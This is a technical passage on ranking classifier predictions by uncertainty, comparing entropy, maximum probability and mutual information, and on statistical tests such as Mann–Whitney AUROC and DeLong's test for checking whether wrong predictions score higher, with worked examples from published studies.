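With two classes, only one class remains besides the predicted one, so $H(r)$ is zero and entropy equals $h(\varepsilon)$. The chance of error, $\varepsilon$, can't exceed one half, and $h(\varepsilon)$ increases with $\varepsilon$ over that range. Predictive entropy and the maximum probability score therefore rank inputs identically, and any difference between their AUROCs on a two-class problem must come from rounding or a programming error.

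With more classes the two can disagree. Compare two inputs for a five-class network:

| Averaged probabilities | $h(\varepsilon)$ | $\varepsilon H(r)$ | Predictive entropy (nats) | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.673 | 0.555 | 1.228 | 0.4 |

The second input has much higher entropy, although its prediction is less likely to be wrong. The second term accounts for the whole difference, because if the prediction is wrong, only one other class is possible for the first input, but four are possible for the second. Someone who can check only one of the two predictions and uses entropy to choose will therefore check the one that is less likely to be wrong.

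The right ranking depends on how the task penalizes mistakes. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best available action, so the loss function determines the measure. If the loss is 1 for any wrong class and 0 for the right one, the expected loss is one minus the largest probability. If the network instead reports all its class probabilities and is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class, the expected loss is the entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) likewise concludes that, in selective prediction, the loss behind the uncertainty score should match the task's loss.

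Flagging misclassifications is a task with 0/1 loss, so in theory the maximum class probability is a better score than entropy when the predicted probabilities are correct. Entropy uses every class's probability and could still do better when the predicted probabilities are wrong.

### Mutual information as avoidable loss

Mutual information has no such link to the chance of error. In the worked example, it is zero for both A and C, although the chance of error is 40% for A and 5% for C.

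The log loss explains what mutual information does measure. Suppose that posterior sample $s$ happened to be the true model, so that class $k$ occurs with probability $p_k^{(s)}$. A network that reports the averaged probabilities $\mu$ would then pay, on average,

$$-\sum_k p_k^{(s)}\log\mu_k=H\big(p^{(s)}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}\,\|\,\mu\big)$$

Even a perfect model, which predicts $p^{(s)}$, would have an expected log loss of $H(p^{(s)})$. The KL term is the regret, the extra loss from not knowing the true model. Since we don't know which sample is true, we average over all of them. The left side then becomes predictive entropy, the first term on the right becomes expected entropy, and the regret becomes mutual information. Mutual information is thus the expected reduction in log loss from learning the true model. It is zero on A because knowing the true model would not reduce the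 loss there, and even that model would be wrong 40% of the time.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, prove that the best policy for avoiding regret is to threshold expected regret, which under log loss is mutual information. The penalty is a fixed $\delta$ for withholding an answer and the regret for giving one. Withholding therefore has the lower expected penalty exactly when the expected regret exceeds $\delta$.

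Under this policy, the system answers A, which is a poor way to reduce errors but sensible in some settings. If the system sends withheld cases to a person who sees the same ambiguous image, that person will make as many mistakes on A as the network does. Sending an input like B is more useful, because someone with more knowledge of the subject could make fewer mistakes on it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of uncertainty might be irrelevant to an agent that has to make a prediction, and the same is true of a user who only wants fewer wrong answers.

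Franc and Paplham tested the idea by fitting cubic curves to simulated data, a regression problem in which they could compute the posterior exactly. Over 3,000 trials, withholding predictions based on epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every training set size. With few training points, using total uncertainty worked almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. As the training set grew, noise came to make up most of the total uncertainty, and the results of using total uncertainty approached those of using noise alone.

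Avoidable log loss is also different from avoidable misclassification. Under 0/1 loss, the expected regret is

$$\frac1S\sum_s\max_k p_k^{(s)}-\max_k\mu_k$$

On B, the samples' largest probabilities are 0.99 and 0.79, which average 0.89, and the largest averaged probability is 0.60. The expected regret is the difference, 0.29. A perfect model would reduce the chance of error by 29 percentage points, from 40% to 11%.

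Hofman and colleagues note that this version is zero whenever all samples favour the same class, however much their probabilities differ. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55. The log-loss regret is 0.29 nats, but the 0/1 regret is zero because the model already predicts the most probable class. Mutual information can therefore be high on an input where better knowledge would not change the predicted class.

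### When avoidable loss and total loss rank inputs alike

Mutual information could still catch most errors if the inputs with the most avoidable loss also had the most total loss. Paplhám and colleagues studied this with a theorem and an experiment.

The theorem concerns a classifier that may withhold answers and has to satisfy two limits at once, one on its average loss and one on its average regret, over the inputs it answers. Let $A(x)$ be the true unavoidable loss on an input and $E(x)$ the true regret, so that their sum is the total expected loss. The rule that answers the most inputs within both limits gives an answer exactly when

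$$(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)\le\tau,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1$$

The value of $\lambda$ depends on how heavily we weight loss and regret. If their weights are $a$ and $b$, the penalty for answering an input is $a(A+E)+bE=aA+(a+b)E$. Dividing by $2a+b$ gives the weighted sum above with $\lambda=(a+b)/(2a+b)$. If only loss matters, as when catching errors, $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is one half, so the best score is total uncertainty. If only regret matters, $a$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 1, so the best score is the regret alone. Since $\lambda$ is never below one half, the unavoidable part never deserves more weight than the avoidable part.

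A network has no access to the true $A$ and $E$, and they can't be calculated from ordinary datasets, which have only one label per image. For the experiment, Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, and treated the proportion who chose each label as its true probability. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. DCIC is a collection of eight datasets of images, with subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscope samples. APPA-REAL has people's guesses of the ages of faces. The researchers compared fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

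For each dataset, the table shows the share of total loss that is regret, followed by two rank correlations. The first compares true loss with true regret across images, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. The second compares two rankings of the fourteen methods, one by how well they find high loss and the other by how well they find high regret. The loss is log loss, except for ages, where it is absolute error. For DCIC and APPA-REAL, the networks learned from either one label per image or the full spread of answers.

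| Data | Training labels | Share of loss that is regret | Loss against regret, across images | League tables of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | One per image | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| DCIC (median) | One per image | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| DCIC (median) | Spread of answers | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | One per image | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| APPA-REAL | Spread of answers | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

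The DCIC medians cover five of the eight datasets. Paplhám and colleagues left out the other three because the regret rankings changed too much when they retrained the networks from different random starting points.

For networks trained in the usual way on one label per image, loss and regret rank the images in almost the same order on CIFAR-10H and on most of DCIC, so a perfect estimate of regret would flag nearly the same images as a perfect estimate of total loss. One plausible reason is that these networks never learn from their training labels which images people disagree about, so they are too confident on those images and their regret is high where the ambiguity is high.

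Training networks on the spread of answers weakens the link, because their predictions then reflect ambiguity correctly and most of the remaining loss is unavoidable. On Treeversity#6, a dataset of tree photographs, the correlation across images fell from 0.95 to 0.52. The correlation between the rankings of methods fell from 0.98 to 0.25, and the methods that best identify avoidable loss on this dataset are no longer the ones that best identify likely errors.

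Mutual information can substitute for total uncertainty when lack of knowledge causes most of the errors, or when the network handles ambiguous inputs especially badly. It becomes a worse substitute as the network's predictions approach the true probabilities, because the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from ambiguity in the inputs.

Two features of the experiment limit how far this carries over to flagging misclassifications. First, the correlations are for the true regret, which mutual information computed from posterior samples only estimates. Second, they use log loss. On CIFAR-10H, method rankings for regret under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44, so a method that is good at finding avoidable log loss may be mediocre at finding avoidable misclassifications.

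Given the theorem, one might combine a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates with suitable weights. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on Pig and Treeversity#6, two datasets where loss and regret clearly differ. They measured the distance from the best achievable trade-offs on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random ordering. Even with weights chosen on the test images themselves, the distances were 0.40 and 0.28, and the combination was typically only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the better estimate alone.

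They also found that a method's success at out-of-distribution detection is a poor predictor of its success at finding regret. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for similar out-of-distribution images and 0.04 for very different ones. The ideal score for detecting outliers compares how common an input is in two sources of data and doesn't depend on the classifier's loss. Good results on outlier detection are therefore weak evidence that a method's mutual information finds avoidable mistakes.

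Human answers are an imperfect substitute for the true probabilities because fifty people can share a misconception, and fifty answers give only a rough estimate of how likely a rare answer is. The regret in the experiment also includes errors from a poor choice of architecture or incomplete training, which more data might not fix. Paplhám and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, so other networks might give different correlations.

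### Objections to mutual information as a measure of ignorance

Some researchers doubt that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that such a measure should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them.

Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Their main example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. One observer considers every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible. Another knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers each equally plausible. Mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first observer and 1 bit, the maximum, for the second, even though the first seems to know less.

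They also object that mutual information changes when a belief shifts without changing shape. Beliefs spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.70 and from 0.45 to 0.85 are equally vague about the chance of heads, but the second has higher mutual information. Wimmer and colleagues give the values as 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but integrating the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is much smaller than they report.

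Another criticism is that mutual information can violate the rule that it should grow when a belief spreads out around the same average. Hofman and two colleagues, who had all co-written the original critique, later showed that it never falls in this case. Entropy is concave, so spreading the samples out lowers their average entropy while the entropy of the average stays the same.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before a model has seen any data, both its total and its epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If both have the same maximum, aleatoric uncertainty would have to be zero, even when the outcome is random.

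The coin example looks different if the aim is to measure avoidable loss. Both observers predict heads with a probability of 50%. If the first observer learned the coin's true chance of heads, the expected log loss would fall by only 0.28 bits, since most of the plausible coins are still hard to predict. The second observer would become certain of the outcome, which would reduce the loss by 1 bit. Franc and Paplham similarly reply that mutual information is the optimal score for their withholding problem, and that the properties the critics call for may not suit it.

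Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) agree that mutual information is flawed, but for a different reason. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, they argue that it wrongly treats the averaged prediction as if it were the true model's. They propose comparing each sample with every other sample, which gives an infinite value when one sample rules out a class that another allows. This measure doesn't match the critics' intuition about the coin either. It is 0.72 bits for the observer who knows nothing and infinite for the one who knows that the coin has two identical sides.

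The critique's experiments are more relevant to catching errors. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and computed the scores from ten networks or ten posterior samples. When they lowered the image resolution to as little as 3×3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply and expected entropy rose, but mutual information mostly stayed low and almost constant. A measure of avoidable loss should behave roughly like this, because the reduced images no longer contain the information needed to classify them.

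When networks were trained on only a small part of the training data, mutual information was often low even though they made many mistakes. More data would clearly have helped, so much of the error was avoidable, but mutual information did not reflect this. Predictive entropy gave more sensible results in most of these tests. The results also depended on how the posterior was sampled. On MNIST, samples from a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network's weights, gave higher mutual information when training data were scarce.

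Bickford Smith and colleagues offer an explanation that treats mutual information as an estimate of how far predictive entropy would fall if the model received unlimited data. The estimate depends on the model's beliefs about what those data would look like, and these beliefs are poor when the model has been trained on few examples. Even in very simple models, where they could compute the posterior exactly, the estimate was inaccurate with few observations and improved with more. They also note that in two earlier small-data studies, assuming that all of the predictive entropy would disappear would have been more accurate than relying on mutual information.

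They recommend dropping the aleatoric–epistemic split and starting from the decision and its loss. Someone who wants to catch misclassifications needs an estimate of total 0/1 loss, so most of the dispute doesn't matter for this purpose. Whether mutual information is called "epistemic" doesn't affect how well it ranks errors.

### Assumptions that can fail

The argument that uncertain predictions are wrong more often assumes correct probabilities, which real networks don't have. Overconfidence doesn't harm the ranking of inputs by uncertainty if it affects all inputs in the same way, but it can if it affects some more than others. Suppose images from one scanner get a top probability of 0.95 but the network is right on only 70% of them, while images from a second scanner get 0.85 and the network is right on 85%. The maximum probability score ranks the second group as riskier, although the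 network is wrong twice as often on the first.

Wrong probabilities can also lead the network to pick a class that isn't truly the most probable. Hu and Xing show that the upper limit on error then no longer holds, although Fano's lower limit applies to any classifier. If the true probabilities are (0.95, 0.05) and the network picks the second class, it is wrong 95% of the time, even though the entropy of the true probabilities is only 0.199 nats. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore warn that a model's uncertainty is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that users need to test it against outside data.

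Another weakness of mutual information is that it averages the regret over models in the posterior, so it is a poor estimate of the actual regret if none of those models is close to the truth. Suppose that every sample gives (0.95, 0.05), as on input C, but the true probabilities are (0.10, 0.90). Mutual information is zero and predictive entropy is 0.199 nats, so neither score flags the prediction, yet the chance of error is 90% and the true log-loss regret is 2.4 nats. Drawing more samples from the same posterior would not help, since they would give the same wrong probabilities. Confident errors like this are a particular danger on data unlike the training set.

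A random labelling mistake in the test set makes a correct, confident prediction count as an error, so the uncertainty scores look worse at flagging errors than they are. When the training set contains random labelling mistakes, the network learns to predict the recorded labels rather than the true classes. If annotators mislabel 10% of the images of some class at random, a perfectly trained network will give images of that class a top probability of about 0.90, even if its top prediction is always the true class.

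Systematic labeling mistakes are worse. If annotators always label one species of plankton as another, the network will learn to predict the wrong species with confidence, and its posterior samples will agree. Test labels from the same annotators will contain the same mistake, so neither the uncertainty scores nor an evaluation of them will reveal it.

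## Testing whether incorrect predictions score higher

If the network's probabilities are roughly correct, its uncertain predictions should be wrong more often. Testing this requires labelled examples that weren't used to train the network or to choose settings such as the dropout rate. Training examples are unsuitable because the network has already fitted their labels and makes unusually few mistakes on them. The network classifies each held-out example and gives it an uncertainty score, and the label shows whether the prediction is right. The scores are then compared to see whether wrong predictions tend to score higher than right ones.

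### The Mann–Whitney test and AUROC

Take ten held-out predictions with these predictive entropies, in nats:

- Wrong: 0.68, 0.61, 0.40, 0.12
- Right: 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.55

The Mann–Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares the score of every wrong prediction with that of every right one. Its statistic $U$ is the number of pairs in which the wrong prediction has the higher score, with ties counting one half. Here the wrong predictions' scores of 0.68 and 0.61 each exceed all six of the right predictions' scores, 0.40 exceeds five and 0.12 exceeds three, so $U=6+6+5+3=20$.

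There are $4\times6=24$ pairs. Dividing $U$ by this number gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, which is the definition of AUROC. With $m$ wrong and $n$ right predictions,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{U}{mn}=\frac{20}{24}=0.83$$

The statistic can also be computed from ranks. In the combined list, sorted from lowest to highest, the wrong predictions have ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 30. Subtracting $m(m+1)/2=10$, the smallest possible sum for four ranks, again gives 20.

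If the score is unrelated to errors, the four wrong predictions are equally likely to occupy any four of the ten ranks, which gives 210 possible choices. One of these gives $U=24$, one gives 23, two give 22, three give 21 and five give 20. Twelve choices therefore give a $U$ of at least 20, so the one-sided p-value is $12/210=0.057$. With only four errors among the ten predictions, an AUROC of 0.83 just misses the usual 5% significance level.

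### Other tests on the same ten predictions

Three other tests are common, and all four assume that the predictions are independent. The p-values in the table are one-sided, for the hypothesis that wrong predictions score higher.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Further assumption | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney | A wrong prediction is as likely to score below a right one as above it | Both groups have the same distribution if the null hypothesis is true | 0.057 |
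| Permutation test on the means | Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" makes no difference | None about the shape of the distribution | 0.067 |
| Welch's t-test | Both groups have the same mean score | The sample means roughly follow a bell curve | 0.09 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Both groups have the same distribution | Scores are continuous, so ties are rare | 0.15 |

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the mean scores by its standard error and doesn't require the two groups to have equal variances. Here the means are 0.453 and 0.225 and the standard error is 0.149, so $t$ is 1.53.

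A permutation test shuffles the labels "right" and "wrong" and recalculates any chosen statistic after each shuffle. In 14 of the 210 possible relabellings, the difference in means is at least as large as the observed one. With larger samples, a few thousand random shuffles are enough. The exact Mann–Whitney test is a permutation test that uses ranks.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here the gap is largest at 0.35 nats, where five sixths of the correct predictions but only a quarter of the incorrect ones score at or below that value. *Semantic Volume* (2025) uses this test to compare how well several scores separate a language model's correct answers from its hallucinated ones. The test responds to any difference between the distributions, including one in spread alone, so it needs more data to detect an upward shift. Its usual two-sided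 version also doesn't show which group scores higher.

Incorrect predictions don't always score higher. In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a dropout network that analysed cough recordings had a mean predictive entropy of 0.451 on incorrect predictions and 0.571 on correct ones. Keeping only the half of its predictions with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. A one-sided test for higher entropy on incorrect predictions would give a p-value near 1 here, which a reader could mistake for no relationship. Reporting the AUROC prevents this mistake, because a value below 0.5 shows that the ranking is reversed.

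### Why rank tests suit entropy

Entropy can't fall below zero, and a good classifier is confident about most inputs, so the entropies of its correct predictions usually cluster near zero with a long tail of higher values. A few predictions in the tail can then have a large effect on the mean and the standard error. Welch's test is still reliable when each group has hundreds of predictions, but there are often fewer errors than that.

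Incorrect predictions can have a higher mean score than correct ones even when most of them score lower. Suppose that all correct predictions score 0.10 nats, nine tenths of the incorrect ones score 0.05, and the remaining tenth score 1.50. The mean for incorrect predictions is 0.195, nearly twice the mean for correct ones, yet the AUROC is only 0.10. In this extreme case, a threshold of 1 nat would still catch a tenth of the errors with no false alarms, so plotting the two distributions is useful in addition to computing a test.

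Ranks also match how people use the scores, because a threshold flags the highest-ranked inputs. Taking logarithms of the entropies preserves their ranking, so it can change the result of a t-test but not that of a Mann–Whitney test.

Rank tests have a weakness too. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* warns that the Mann–Whitney test can give a small p-value because two groups differ in spread, even when their means and medians are equal. The Brunner–Munzel test is a variant that allows for unequal spread. A confidence interval for the AUROC that doesn't assume equal distributions also allows for this, and it shows the size of the effect.

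### Effect size and p-value

With larger samples, the Mann–Whitney p-value comes from a bell-curve approximation. If the score is unrelated to errors, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation that depends only on the two sample sizes:

$$z=\frac{\text{AUROC}-0.5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}}$$

With 1,000 wrong and 9,000 right predictions, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.0096 under the null hypothesis. An AUROC of 0.55 therefore gives a $z$ of about 5.2 and a one-sided p-value of about one in ten million. But a score with this AUROC is nearly useless for flagging errors. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same variance, flagging the 1,000 most uncertain predictions would catch about 130 errors, compared with 100 for flagging at random.

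The p-value is used to judge whether there is any relationship, and the AUROC measures how strong it is. No particular AUROC makes a score good enough, because AUROC doesn't account for how much harm different mistakes cause. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes this point about diagnostic models. It also applies to flagging errors, where a missed error may do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

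The formula also shows that precision depends mainly on the number of errors, $m$. When correct predictions greatly outnumber errors, the standard deviation is close to $1/\sqrt{12m}$. With ten errors it is about 0.09, and adding thousands of correct predictions barely reduces it. Authors should therefore report the number of errors as well as the size of the test set.

Many papers report only mean entropies, but these can be converted to an approximate AUROC if the standard deviations are available. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the means divided by a typical standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves, the difference between a random wrong score and a random right score does too, and

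$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d=\frac{\bar H_{\text{wrong}}-\bar H_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{wrong}}^2+s_{\text{right}}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\bar H$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy within a group, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

*A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) reports the mean entropies of four dropout networks and calls entropy a reliable proxy for confidence because wrong predictions had a higher mean than correct ones in all four. The last two columns give the paper's figures after the conversion.

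| Network and data | Mean entropy, right | Mean entropy, wrong | $d$ | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.0912 | 1.0986 | 1.32 | 0.82 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.3816 | 0.3895 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.3283 | 1.3418 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.4056 | 1.4204 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The network with the smallest difference in mean entropy between wrong and correct predictions, 0.0074 nats, separates them by far the best, because its entropies hardly vary. The other three networks rank errors only slightly better than chance. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the 95% interval for the mean entropy of wrong predictions is ±0.089, which is eleven times the difference between the means and implies only about three errors.

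### A vegetation classifier

In *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification*, Datta, Sakib and Paul (2026) found a clear but moderate relationship between uncertainty and error. They trained a small neural network to sort locations in a Colorado watershed into 29 types of land cover, such as wet alpine meadow or sandstone outcrop, using eight measurements from aerial surveys. They then ran the network 50 times on each of 370 test locations with dropout switched on.

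The network was right at 224 locations and wrong at 146. Mean predictive entropy was 1.794 nats for wrong predictions and 1.512 for right ones (Cohen's $d=0.716$). Datta and colleagues had specified in advance that wrong predictions should score higher, and a one-sided Mann–Whitney test gave $p=1.18\times10^{-10}$.

They calculated $d$ with the average of the two variances, which differs from the usual textbook version but is what the conversion requires. The conversion gives $\Phi(0.506)$, an AUROC of about 0.69. The p-value allows a check that doesn't assume normal distributions. It corresponds to a $z$ of 6.34, and the AUROC's standard deviation for 146 and 224 predictions is 0.0307, so the AUROC is about $0.5+6.34\times0.0307=0.69$. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.64 to 0.75.

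When a wrong prediction is paired with a correct one, the wrong one has the lower entropy in about three pairs out of ten. Under the bell-curve assumption, checking the most uncertain third of the predictions would find about half of the errors. The remaining predictions would have an error rate of about 30%, compared with 39% for all predictions.

This test covers only the neural network, which was 61% accurate. The classifier that Datta and colleagues recommend combines it with several decision-tree models and was 80% accurate, but they did not test whether entropy finds that classifier's errors.

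### A genetic-disease classifier

*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (Keerthana and Hussain, 2026) provides much weaker evidence. Their network sorts patient records into five groups using twelve measurements, such as haemoglobin level. Keerthana and Hussain could not confirm whether the records come from real patients. The network got 10 of 150 test records wrong. They divided the records into thirds by predictive entropy.

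| Predictive entropy | Records | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| Middle third | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Highest third | 50 | 6 | 88% |

Keerthana and Hussain conclude that uncertainty is measurably related to correctness, because the most uncertain third contains 60% of the errors. If entropy were unrelated to errors, each error would have a one-in-three chance of falling in that third. The chance of six or more out of ten is then

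$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\left(\tfrac13\right)^k\left(\tfrac23\right)^{10-k}=0.077$$

Accounting for each third having exactly 50 cases lowers this only to 0.070. The other comparison, that errors were twice as common in the highest third as in the lowest, is even weaker, because if nine errors fall at random into two equal groups, a given group gets at least six of them about 25% of the time.

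The middle third had only one error and the lowest third had three, so the error rate doesn't rise steadily with entropy. Keerthana and Hussain rightly attribute this to the small sample, but the same caution applies to the six errors in the highest third.

Dividing the scores into thirds also discards information. The same counts could give any AUROC from 0.45 to 0.77, depending on where the errors fall within each third. A Mann–Whitney test on the 150 entropies would have used the full ranking, although with ten errors the AUROC must exceed about 0.66 to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. Ranking the records by entropy was hardly better than ranking them at random, with an AURC (a summary of the error rate at every level of coverage) of 0.0662, compared with an average of 0.0667 for a random ranking.

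### Comparing two scores

Choosing between predictive entropy and mutual information requires testing the difference between them directly. A p-value of 0.03 for one and 0.08 for the other isn't enough, because such a gap can easily arise by chance. The test must also account for both scores coming from the same predictions and tending to rise and fall together.

DeLong's test does this for AUROC. For each wrong prediction, it takes the share of right predictions that score lower. For each right prediction, it takes the share of wrong predictions that score higher. Both sets of shares average to the AUROC. With two scores, the test subtracts one score's share from the other's for each prediction and uses the variances of these differences:

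$$z=\frac{\text{AUROC}_1-\text{AUROC}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s^2_{\text{wrong}}}{m}+\dfrac{s^2_{\text{right}}}{n}}}$$

Suppose the ten predictions from the first example, in the same order, have mutual information of 0.30, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.02 (wrong) and 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.25 (right). The wrong predictions score higher in 15 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.625, compared with 0.833 for entropy. The variances of the differences are 0.0625 for wrong predictions and 0.0104 for right ones, which gives a standard error of 0.132, a $z$ of 1.58 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.11. Treating the two AUROCs as if they came from separate test sets would nearly double the standard error and reduce $z$ to 0.81. Ten predictions are too few for the bell-curve approximation, but the example still shows that pairing can reduce the standard error.

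A paired bootstrap is more flexible:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size by picking predictions at random with replacement.
2. Compute both AUROCs on it and record the difference.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval.

Datta and colleagues use this procedure to compare the F1-scores, a measure of classification quality, of whole classifiers. To calculate the p-value, they count the differences on each side of zero, add 1 to the smaller count, divide by the number of repetitions plus 1, and double the result. With 1,000 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.002. Unlike DeLong's test, the bootstrap works for any measure of performance.

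Pairing matters most when two scores are nearly the same. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), mutual information and the standard deviation of the probabilities across passes had rank correlations mostly between 0.85 and 0.98 on test samples. With a large test set, a paired test could find a statistically significant difference between two such scores that is too small to matter in practice.

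### Common mistakes

**Correlated samples.** An image segmentation network classifies every pixel, so one 512-by-512 image gives 262,144 predictions. Neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together and to have similar scores, which makes ordinary p-values far too small. Repeat scans of one patient cause the same problem. If each patient contributes $c$ predictions whose scores have correlation $\rho$, a mean over $N$ predictions is only as precise as a mean over $N/(1+(c-1)\rho)$ independent ones. *Multimodal physiological signal learning for clinical sleep respiratory event recognition* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 54,370 half-minute recordings from 83 patients, about 655 each. Even a correlation of 0.05 would make these equivalent to about 1,600 independent recordings.

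One remedy is to resample patients instead of individual predictions. Qin and colleagues did so when they compared their classifier with a rival at detecting breathing problems. On their clinical data, the interval for the difference in AUROC included zero, even though their classifier had the higher average. They were less careful with uncertainty. They plotted the scores of right and wrong predictions for only one of five test folds and did not test the difference statistically. Another option is to average the uncertainty of right and wrong predictions within each subject before comparing them, as *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice* (2023) does in a study of automated sleep scoring. *ULV* extends the rank-sum test to data with many measurements per subject.

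Correlated data are even more misleading when split at random. Furlong, Alsafadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift*, predicted a power disturbance in a nuclear reactor from measurements at 49 fuel positions, taken 24 times per operating cycle. They shuffled these measurements before splitting them, so a test example could come from the same position as a training example, only slightly later in the cycle. A test on such data measures how well a score finds errors on near-repeats of the training examples. Even so, Furlong and colleagues judged from a plot that wrong predictions were not well correlated with mutual information.

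Testing five scores on four datasets takes 20 tests. If none of the scores works and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. Dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, here to 0.0025, keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%. The vegetation result would still be significant after correcting for millions of tests.

A p-value accounts for chance in which test inputs were drawn, but not for chance in training. A network trained from another random starting point makes different mistakes and gives different scores. Datta and colleagues repeated their main experiment with five random seeds but tested entropy with only one, so their tiny p-value applies only to that network. Supporting a claim about a method requires training several networks and reporting the AUROC of each. Pooling their predictions into one large test doesn't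 work, because every test input then appears several times.

Pooling classes of different difficulty can raise the AUROC even when the scores don't separate wrong predictions from correct ones within any class. For example, a hard class might have 100 predictions, half of them wrong, and an easy class 900, 5% of them wrong. If every prediction in the hard class scores higher than every prediction in the easy class, but the scores within each class are random, the AUROC is 0.5 within each class and 0.74 when the classes are pooled. The pooled ranking finds errors only by identifying the hard class, which the predicted label may already reveal. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues, 2022) may be an example of this effect. It describes a network that sorted points in the Atlantic into six types of ocean dynamics. Entropy was clearly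 higher for wrong predictions, but both the errors and the highest entropies were concentrated in one poorly defined type. Computing the AUROC separately for each predicted class would show whether entropy adds information beyond the predicted label.

**Comparing models that make different errors.** Suppose a better network corrects the two most uncertain mistakes in the first example and gives both inputs a score of 0.03, with everything else unchanged. It makes two errors instead of four, but its AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.75 because the remaining errors are harder to spot. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) therefore argues that AUROCs for detecting misclassifications can't be compared directly between models.

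*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) argues that AUROC doesn't reward inaccurate models. Across 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the classifier with the highest AUROC was the fourth most accurate. This shows that less accurate models don't generally get higher AUROCs, but errors may still be harder to detect for one model than for another. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) says AUROC can be safely compared between datasets because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. That holds if only the proportion of errors changes, but switching models also changes which inputs are misclassified and what scores they get.

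The area under the precision–recall curve, another common measure, has the additional problem that it depends on the error rate. A random score's expected area roughly equals the error rate, so *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that a model can do better on this measure simply by making more mistakes. DeLong's test and the paired bootstrap on AUROC are best used to compare different scores computed on one model's predictions. For different models, it is more useful to compare how many errors remain after the same share of each model's predictions is withheld.

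## Choosing which predictions to trust or discard

An uncertainty score becomes a decision once someone sets a threshold and withholds every prediction that scores above it. Where the threshold belongs depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with no answer. Chow worked out the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a withheld one cost $c$. Answering input $x$ has an expected cost equal to its chance of error, while withholding always costs $c$, so the cheaper choice is to withhold when

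$$\varepsilon(x)=1-\max_k\mu_k>c$$

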